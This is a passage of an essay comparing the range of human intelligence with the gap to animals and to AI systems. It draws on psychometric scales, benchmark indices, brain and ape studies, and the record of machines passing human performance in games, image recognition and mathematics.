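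Because the difficulty comes from the hint, Hernández-Orallo can rate questions that no person or machine can yet answer, which is necessary for measuring the gap above. The ratings still depend heavily on the reference machine. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the twelve language models he tested, had an expected accuracy of two thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits when one small model was the reference, and at 194 bits when the reference was an even smaller model. No people took the test, so this scale also lacks the human range.

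### Rating the questions

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. The theory places people and questions on the same line. The chance that someone with ability *C* correctly answers a question of difficulty *D* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is a slope, which determines how sharply the question separates weak from strong test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with the question in the place of the opponent.

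Testers estimate all of these numbers from the answers alone, so the results depend on who took the test. Zhou and colleagues point out that this method works well for people because human populations change slowly. But the population of AI systems changes within months, and each new group of models can alter the estimates for the old ones.

They therefore rate the demands of a question directly on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, one covers how unusual a question is and one covers how long it takes. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, from 0 to "5 or above". A system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, where it answered 62%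 of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues used the human population as a rough guide to keep the scales comparable with one another. About one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question of level *l*, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. This method also has a limit, because level 11 would correspond to one person in ten billion, and fewer people than that are alive. Tasks can be harder still, but counting the people who succeed can't show how much harder.

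The population figures were a rule of thumb, which Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) have tried to improve on in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They say that "human level" in AI research often means the level of whichever people were easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They took questions with known human results, many of them from international school surveys, and asked a language model to estimate the share *p* of the world's population that would get each one right, allowing for age, education, health and language. The level of a question is −log*_B*(*p*), where the base *B* sets the size of the unit and is different for each ability. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3 if the base is 10, and at about level 10 if it is 2.

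On these adjusted scales, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The method did well when Romero and colleagues used it to predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's. But nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the world figures are still a language model's estimates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely cited single number for the capability of AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. Few models have taken all of them, and a score near 0% or 100% on a benchmark reveals little about a model's ability. But if models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed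 the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models.

The index uses the formula from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. An example from Epoch AI shows why raw percentages are a poor guide. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on the index but have different slopes, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

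The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Ho and colleagues show that the predicted scores stay exactly the same if one adds a constant to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by the same factor and adjusts the slopes to compensate. Epoch AI set the zero point and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves".

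Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time, in the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out. At that pace, the 24 points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-5, which scores 150, represent about 1.7 years of progress. Fable 5.2 can't be called 16% more capable, because that percentage depends on the scores Epoch AI chose for its two reference models. If it had set them at 0 and 20 instead of 130 and 150, Fable 5.2's score would be 44, more than twice GPT-5's 20, and every prediction would be the same.

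The index's points also aren't multiples of human ability, since it has no zero point based on human ability and people aren't among its test-takers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has added human results to a similar scale. It warns that a model at the level of a "domain expert" matches experts' accuracy on a particular set of closed-ended questions, which is much less than matching them at their work.

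### Differences and ratios

Even a scale with a true zero doesn't determine how far apart minds are. Suppose that some measure counts the problems a mind can solve in a year, and that a chimpanzee solves 1, the least able person 50, Einstein 200 and a machine 800. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Chimpanzee to least able person | Least able person to Einstein | Einstein to machine |
|---|---|---|---|
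| Difference | 49 | 150 | 600 |
| Ratio | 50 times | 4 times | 4 times |

If we compare the scores by their differences, the human range is three times as wide as the gap between the chimpanzee and the least able person, and Einstein belongs far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him. If we compare the same scores by their ratios, the least able person and Einstein are close together and the chimpanzee is far below both, as Yudkowsky drew them. The machine's lead over Einstein is four times the human range by differences, but exactly as large as that range by ratios. Using ratios therefore makes the human range look narrow and also makes this machine's lead look smaller.

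The same thing happens with real measurements. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability *C* on their original scale roughly predicts its time horizon, meaning the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, a version of o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. The formula gives them time horizons of roughly 4, 30 and 180 minutes. The second increase in minutes is almost six times as large as the first because the formula converts equal steps in ability into equal ratios in time. When the index was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Fable 5.2's lead of 24 points over GPT-5 would mean a time horizon about 28 times as long.

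Which comparison to use depends on the purpose. Differences matter to somebody who needs 600 more problems solved. Ratios are more useful for estimating how long steady exponential growth would take to get from one level to another. Calling machines "far" above people, or Einstein "close" to the least able person, is incomplete without saying which comparison is meant.

### One number for an uneven mind

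An index that gives each mind a single ability value also assumes that minds differ in only one way. In the formula behind the ECI, a higher ability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. Suppose a person gets 95% on a set of visual puzzles and 25% on a science exam, while a model gets 40% and 90%. The formula can't reproduce both results, because whichever of the two has the higher ability should score higher on both tests, so it has to treat part of the data as error.

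Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, but they use one because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models did the reverse. Different AI models learn from similar data by similar methods. People and machines have much less in common, so a single number is likely to describe them less accurately.

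How uneven a machine's abilities look depends on the tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Systems that did impressively on complex benchmarks solved only about half of these tests, many of which are simple for humans. Those models are old now, but the scoring method has a limit that also applies to newer models. Scores run from 0% to 100%, where 100% represents the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. A machine far better than people at mathematics still can't score above 100%, so the score measures how much a machine lacks but not how far ahead it is.

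Zhou and colleagues keep the abilities separate. In their illustration, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would instead predict success, since the system's average is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25. Separate levels don't give an overall distance between a machine and people, which would again depend on how the abilities are weighted.

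## Evidence from animals and from differences between people

Mice, chimpanzees and people all think with neurons, so biologists can compare them in units that have a true zero, such as grams of brain or numbers of cells. A popular measure adjusts brain mass for the size of the body. The encephalization quotient (EQ), which the neuroscientist Harry Jerison developed, divides an animal's brain mass by the mass one would expect in a mammal of its size. In the usual version,

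expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3),

with both masses in grams. For a person of 70 kilograms, the formula gives 204 grams. The actual brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so the quotient is about 7.4.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander, who at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, uses the encephalization quotient (EQ) to examine the wide scale. He takes rounded EQs of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by difference (5 units against 2). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use. Brain weights and neuron counts give the same two answers, so they don't settle the question.

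| | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 times, or 2 more | 3 times, or 5 more |
| Brain mass | 0.4 g | 400 g | 1,500 g | 1,000 times, or 400 g more | 3.8 times, or 1,100 g more |
| Neurons | 71 million | 28 billion | 86 billion | 390 times, or 28 billion more | 3.1 times, or 58 billion more |

The EQ is a poor guide to what animals can do. Herculano-Houzel (2009) points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The EQ also changes with body weight, even when the brain stays the same. If the 70-kilogram person gained 30 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7.4 to 5.8.

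Brain mass is misleading too, at least when comparing different groups of mammals. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion. Rodent species with larger brains have larger neurons, while neurons stay about the same size across primates. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would therefore need a 35-kilogram brain.

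A 1.5-kilogram brain that fits the primate pattern should have about 93 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel's group counted 86 billion in people. Goriely (2024) asked in *Eighty-six billion and counting* whether anyone really knows the number, and Lent (2025) defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. An error of ten billion either way would hardly affect the comparison with other species. The human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up, at least in its number of cells.

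But more neurons don't guarantee more intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. However, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while the human cerebral cortex alone has 16 billion.

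Ability may not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. She expects ability to grow faster than the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, and she thinks there may be thresholds. Three times as many neurons can form about nine times as many pairs, and the number of possible larger groups grows faster still. If she is right, the step in ability from gorilla to human could be far larger than the step from baboon to gorilla, though nobody has a scale of ability to check this.

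Alexander also uses brain size to compare the range among humans with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. He calls the spread and the gap roughly equal, and suggests that the village idiot may be as far from Einstein as from a chimpanzee.

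This comparison doesn't work, because a pattern between species need not hold within one. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) found that mice with larger brains don't have more neurons than other mice. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of three counts, reports that the number of neurons in the cortex can differ by 100% or more among people. Brain size, however, is only weakly related to intelligence among people. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, less than the average man's.

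### Apes and children on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks tested how well participants handled space, quantities and causes, for example by tracking a hidden reward as it moved. The social tasks tested learning from others, communication, and understanding what others see or intend. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests.

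| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

On the physical tasks, the children did no better overall than the chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children were right about twice as often as the chimpanzees. Humans designed and ran the tests, which could have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better when the other participant is an ape.

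The percentages don't measure how far apart the species are, because participants could get a third or half of the answers right by guessing on some tasks, while guessing didn't help on others. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compares apes at or near maturity with young children.

The tests may also be too coarse to separate animals with very different brains. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a similar result for ravens, which have about 2 billion neurons, compared with a chimpanzee's 28 billion. Either these animals are about as able as apes, or the tests miss much of the difference.

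### A chimpanzee's memory

In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for about two thirds of a second, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

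But Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students hadn't practised. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after practice. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) reports that the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students to do better than him. Four people are a small sample, but they are enough to show that people can match Ayumu's score.

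People have better working memory than chimpanzees in general. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and concludes that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with seven, give or take two, for people. It puts chimpanzees at the level of children aged four or five. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a test in which chimpanzees matched seven-year-old children at continually updating what they remembered.

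The number of items held in memory has a true zero and applies to both species, so it allows a small version of Yudkowsky's comparison. If a chimpanzee can hold 2 items, an adult with a poor memory 5 and an adult with a good memory 9, the two adults differ by 4 items, and the chimpanzee and the adult with a poor memory differ by 3. As ratios, the first gap is a factor of 1.8 and the second a factor of 2.5. The range among people is therefore similar in size to the gap between chimpanzees and people on this ability. Some psychologists think people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven with memory tricks, which would put people closer to chimpanzees.

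### Better brains or accumulated culture?

People can hold a few more items in memory than chimpanzees, and children only matched chimpanzees on physical tasks. These differences seem too small to explain why people have physics and chimpanzees don't. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of the gap to culture. According to their cultural intelligence hypothesis, people evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them. Children use these skills to learn what earlier generations worked out, including language and mathematics. The rival view is that larger brains made people better at all kinds of thinking. That view predicts that children would outperform chimpanzees by as much on physical tasks as on social ones, but they didn't.

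The children beat the apes on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as why a container makes a noise. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the distinctive human ability could be a more general one, reasoning about hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

Culture may also have improved individual brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of two species. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species whose members have more chances to learn from one another also evolve to be better at learning alone.

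What the human lead over chimpanzees implies about machines depends on how much of it comes from better brains and how much from culture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that modern adults can solve 50 times as many problems as chimpanzees, with better brains accounting for a factor of 5 and culture for a factor of 10. A machine whose design was as far ahead of human brains as human brains are ahead of chimpanzee brains, and which had the same culture as people, would solve 5 times as many problems as people do. Someone who used the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans as a guide would expect 50 times as many.

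However, a machine can acquire culture much faster than people can. Humanity took thousands of generations to build up its knowledge, and each person spends about twenty years learning a small part of it. A language model can train in months on a large share of everything people have written. If culture explains most of the human lead over apes, such a machine could gain most of that lead without being better designed than a brain. It would still need to be able to absorb the material. The apes in Herrmann's study grew up in close contact with people but did not pick up language or learn to copy a demonstration as the children did.

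Once a machine knows what people know, it has to make its own discoveries, and its progress could slow because it has no more human answers to learn from. But copies of a program could pool their discoveries, as Bostrom expects, so machines might accumulate knowledge far faster than people did. The cultural explanation therefore doesn't imply that the gap between people and smarter machines must be small.

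### How much people differ

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later created a widely used IQ test for adults, tried to measure the human range in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. He collected about ninety sets of measurements, some of them covering nearly 100,000 people. In each he took the 2nd and the 999th person out of every thousand and divided the larger value by the smaller. He left out the most extreme cases because errors affect them most. Stephenson (1936), in a review also called *The Range of Human Capacities*, lists some of the ratios:

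| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they usually believe. Stephenson broadly agreed, but objected that the ratio of high to low scores on a mental test depends on how the test works. In an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the people ranked 2nd and 999th scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He argued that a longer test and a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. This objection doesn't apply to body weight or the high jump, whose zero points aren't a matter of choice.

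Wechsler's method also excludes geniuses like Einstein, who are much rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve, and the 999th person in a thousand has 2.5 times as much of it as the 2nd. That person would then have 1.4 times the average, and the best of eight billion people would have only about 1.9 times the average. But this estimate extends the curve far beyond the range Wechsler's method covers, and he found that hardly any of his measurements followed a bell curve.

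Output varies much more than this. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, according to AI Impacts. He argued that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising an important result and finishing the write-up, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight abilities would then produce 1.5⁸ times as much, or about 26 times.

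Modest differences in ability could therefore produce large differences in achievement, which is roughly what Wechsler believed about genius. The same arithmetic could make a machine's lead in output much larger than its lead in any single ability. But one weakness could remove most of that lead. A machine twice as good as the best scientist at seven of the eight things, but only a hundredth as good at the eighth, would produce only 1.28 times as much (2⁷ × 0.01).

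Contest scores can suggest an even wider range. A third of the Putnam entrants scored zero in one round, and most entrants were above average at mathematics, so a far larger share of the general population would probably score zero. But AI Impacts warns that such differences may partly reflect training or motivation. The number test shows how much training can matter, since untrained students got about 40% right and the two people who practised reached about 80%.

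Alexander suggests that people may also vary so much at chess or mental arithmetic because the brain didn't evolve for either. He imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She can build a calculator out of the blocks, but it will manage only a few operations a second. Similarly, a bad chess player may be using a tiny part of the brain's power on the game, and a master much more. The human range at chess would then reflect how well people can apply their brains to the game more than how powerful those brains are. Alexander doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people also vary a lot at driving, which relies on abilities that the brain did evolve for.

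### Harmful mutations

Even large differences in intelligence between people may be weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better mind, because the balance between harmful mutations and natural selection makes people differ regardless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each child is born with one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and that each such mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by 1%. Selection then removes about 1% of these mutations in every generation. Once people carry 100 of them on average, selection removes one per person, which balances the one that arrives. The number varies by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so about 95% of people carry between 80 and 120.

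People would therefore differ in intelligence, and the calculation doesn't depend on how long the brain took to evolve. AI Impacts compares this with breaking a random part of a machine. The machine gets worse, but that doesn't show that it was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. By the same argument, a wide range of human intelligence need not take machines a long time to cross. Other facts about people would be more informative. For example, if people became much smarter when their brains used more energy, that would suggest that giving a machine more resources could improve it a lot.

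Alexander doubts that mutations explain enough, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein. He suggests that this impression may be wrong, and imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If the human design is that far above the chimpanzee's, mutations can make some people much less able than Einstein and still leave them well ahead of any ape. He compares this to body size, which varies most among whales, because a body plan that permits enormous animals also permits enormous differences between them. Alexander finds it shocking that people might be so far beyond other animals, but says he has trouble thinking of another explanation for such a wide human range.

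### Minds above the human range

If everyone carries harmful mutations, even the most intelligent person alive falls short of what the human design allows. In the example with 100 mutations, someone with none would be ten standard deviations from the average, further than anyone among eight billion people is likely to be.

Alexander cites a similar calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who estimates that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. A simple model gives the same figure. If 10,000 genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence by the same small amount, and both versions are equally common, a person with the better version of every one would be √10,000 = 100 standard deviations above average. Both calculations assume that small effects keep adding up far beyond the observed range. They make it plausible that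 a human-type brain could be better, but the size of the improvement is a guess.

The human brain has roughly tripled in size since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, while keeping the usual primate ratio of neurons to mass. If this growth accounts for most of the human lead in intelligence, then intelligence may be easy to increase once a mind has the right basic design. Alexander compares such a mind to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He notes that AI was different when he wrote, because improving a chess program or self-driving car took a lot of extra work.

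The argument that intelligence can grow easily is weaker if culture produced most of people's lead over other animals, and it rests on a single species. Like Yudkowsky's argument from the growth of our ancestors' brains, it also relies on evidence that stops at the human level, because biologists have no animal more intelligent than people to study.

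## The record of machines reaching and passing human performance

Machines have gone from beginner level to superhuman at several tasks, and researchers recorded their performance along the way. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts used these records to work out how long that took for each task. Grace wanted to know how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's.

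### How long machines took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the bottom of the human range at an Elo rating of 800, typical of a beginner, and the top at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record from 2014. The first complete chess program dates from 1957, and a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec rates a machine of that year at about 800, though Moravec seems to have named no source. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Carlsen's later record, so machines took 49 years to cross the human range. Counting Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end point would shorten this to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

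The record for Go is less complete. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings, so the 1987 estimate rests on informed guesses. It is clearer when programs passed the best players. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him. Programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best human player.

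Machines passed people much faster at image classification. The usual test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five guesses allowed for each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The better of two trained people, who had first learned many of the 1,000 categories, got 94.9%. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, and a Microsoft network passed the better trained person in 2015 with 95.5%. Going from untrained to trained human performance took programs three years, after about 14 years in which they did worse than untrained people.

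AI Impacts (2020) also gives estimates for English draughts (checkers) and the video game StarCraft. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, adds limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of the bets.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above every human rating, 2006 | 49 |
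| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| Limit poker | better than average, 1997 | unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Image classification | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

These rows don't all cover the same range of human skill. The poker figure starts at above-average play because developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals, so nobody knows when a program first passed a beginner. The image figure depends on which people the programs are compared with. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the trained person's score as average and calls programs superhuman only from 2017, when one made half as many errors as that person.

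### Does a slow crossing mean a wide range?

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued that machines probably move through the range of human ability slowly. They had taken about four decades to do so in chess and about two in backgammon, and programs for Go, poker, translation and driving seemed to be making similarly gradual progress. If machines improve at a fairly steady pace and still need decades to get from the level of the weakest people to that of the best, those people must be far apart in ability. Grace expected general AI to progress gradually too, because it would combine many skills that each pass through the human range at a different time. It therefore wouldn't go from the level of the least able worker to that of an AI researcher overnight.

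Comparing the time machines took to reach the human range with the time they took to cross it helps to tell a wide range from slow progress. Chess programs spent almost no time below the range, because they played about as well as a human beginner as soon as they could play a complete game. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and over 30 more to cross the human range. Both games fit Hofstadter's drawing better than Yudkowsky's. Image classification fits Yudkowsky's, since programs spent 14 years below the range and three inside it.

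Grace was cautious about her own inference, partly because chess programs may gain less from better hardware than minds do. They gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, there were about 24 doublings in 49 years, worth roughly 700 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points between a beginner and Rybka. Better programming must account for the rest. Brains may gain much more from each doubling in size. Grace combined the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence with a guess about how intelligence affects chess, and estimated a gain of about 300 points per doubling. A machine that improved at this rate would cross the same 2,100 points in seven doublings, while a chess program relying on hardware alone would need 35 to 70.

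### What the crossing times measure

A beginner and a champion differ mostly in training. Carlsen set his record at 23, so he went from beginner to that rating in less than half the time machines took to cover the same range. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter were arguing about how much brains differ from one another, but most of the 2,100 points may reflect how much studying chess improves a single brain's play. This weakens chess as evidence about talent. It matters less for estimating how long an AI that can do a job badly will take to do it better than any expert, because the experts have already been trained.

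Board games may also be unusual. Grace points out that programs for chess, Go, poker and backgammon use different methods, but the problems are similar enough that all four could be exceptions. The fast crossings she knew of were in narrow or easy tasks, such as arithmetic and simple board games.

ImageNet may be a narrow task as well. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed recognition programs in real-world use, even though the programs did well on standard image collections. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a study that allowed more than one correct label per picture and scored objects separately from living things. On the objects, the median person got 99% right and the best model 95%. On the original test, many human errors came from confusing dog breeds or not knowing that a category existed. The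 range of human scores that machines crossed in three years therefore largely reflected how well people knew ImageNet's categories. People differ much less in their ability to see what is in front of them, and machines took longer to match that ability.

One problem with assuming steady progress is that programs changed in kind along the way. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each position offers about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a slow, regular increase in depth. cnq7, a commenter on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, made this point and added that strong human players instead learn which moves aren't worth considering.

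Go programs took decades to improve from beginner to strong amateur, then about half a year to rise through the professional ranks. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

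*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and overtook Stockfish, the best existing engine, within hours by playing against itself. It then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Researchers took 49 years to build a program that could pass human players at chess, while AlphaZero passed them within a few hours of training. Bostrom's "few moments later" fairly describes AlphaZero's training, but the 49 years are a better guide to when a new ability will arrive, since somebody had to invent AlphaZero before it could train.

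### Scott Alexander's explanations

Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's drawing with Grace's data. He suggested, among other possibilities, that harmful mutations make people vary, or that people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among them are large. On a scale he invented, with chimpanzees at 20 and Einstein at 200, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee could need about fifty more to pass Einstein at the same pace. He thought machines might take just as long to cross the human range in common sense or political skill.

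Another possible explanation is that the brain did not evolve for chess. Alexander suggests that the worst human players may play almost as badly as anyone can, in which case a machine enters the human range as soon as it can play at all, as AI Impacts found. Some masters, meanwhile, report simply "seeing" patterns on the board, as though they were using the brain's visual machinery to play. The image record also fits this explanation. Everyone's brain has evolved machinery for sight, which would explain why machines needed 14 years to match even untrained people. Driving is still the exception. It also uses evolved abilities, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have stalled between the worst drivers and the best.

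His remaining candidate is an uneven profile of skills. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they handled ice and animals on the road badly. Perhaps machines spend little time at human level in any single skill, and only the average of their very good and very bad skills falls within the human range. In chess, similarly, players developed tactics that exploited blind spots in superhuman computers' reasoning, according to *Diversifying AI* (2023). For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a computer together could also beat either alone.

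Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A commenter, alexsloat, offered a good answer. People only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody stages a match between accountants and spreadsheets. The tasks with famous histories are therefore the ones on which machines spent a long time near human level, and a list of crossing times drawn from them will make slow crossings look more typical than they are.

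### Mathematics from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI has since risen quickly through levels of human performance in mathematics, which is a broad task. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that every AI system struggled with simple primary-school word problems in 2021. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) notes that people were still mocking language models in 2023 for failing to multiply reliably. High-school mathematics remained a challenge in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school pupils in the world.

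Mathematicians next tested AI on research problems. On 5 February 2026, a group called First Proof released ten questions that its members had solved but not published, so that no model could have read the answers. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes the project as an attempt at a more realistic test than olympiad problems. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second round. Four AI systems between them earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

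OpenAI had already announced in May that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts this among the significant contributions that AI systems have made on their own. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes had still come on the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

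Two months later the successes covered most of mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and that the average result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. One paper, which took much more computing, proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros lie on a single line.

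If the human range in mathematics runs from a child who can do word problems to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, machines crossed it in at most five years, a tenth of the time they took in chess. They hadn't securely reached the bottom in late 2021, and they had passed the top by October 2026. The stretch from the best school pupils to the Riemann hypothesis, which covers most of what people mean by mathematical genius, took 16 months.

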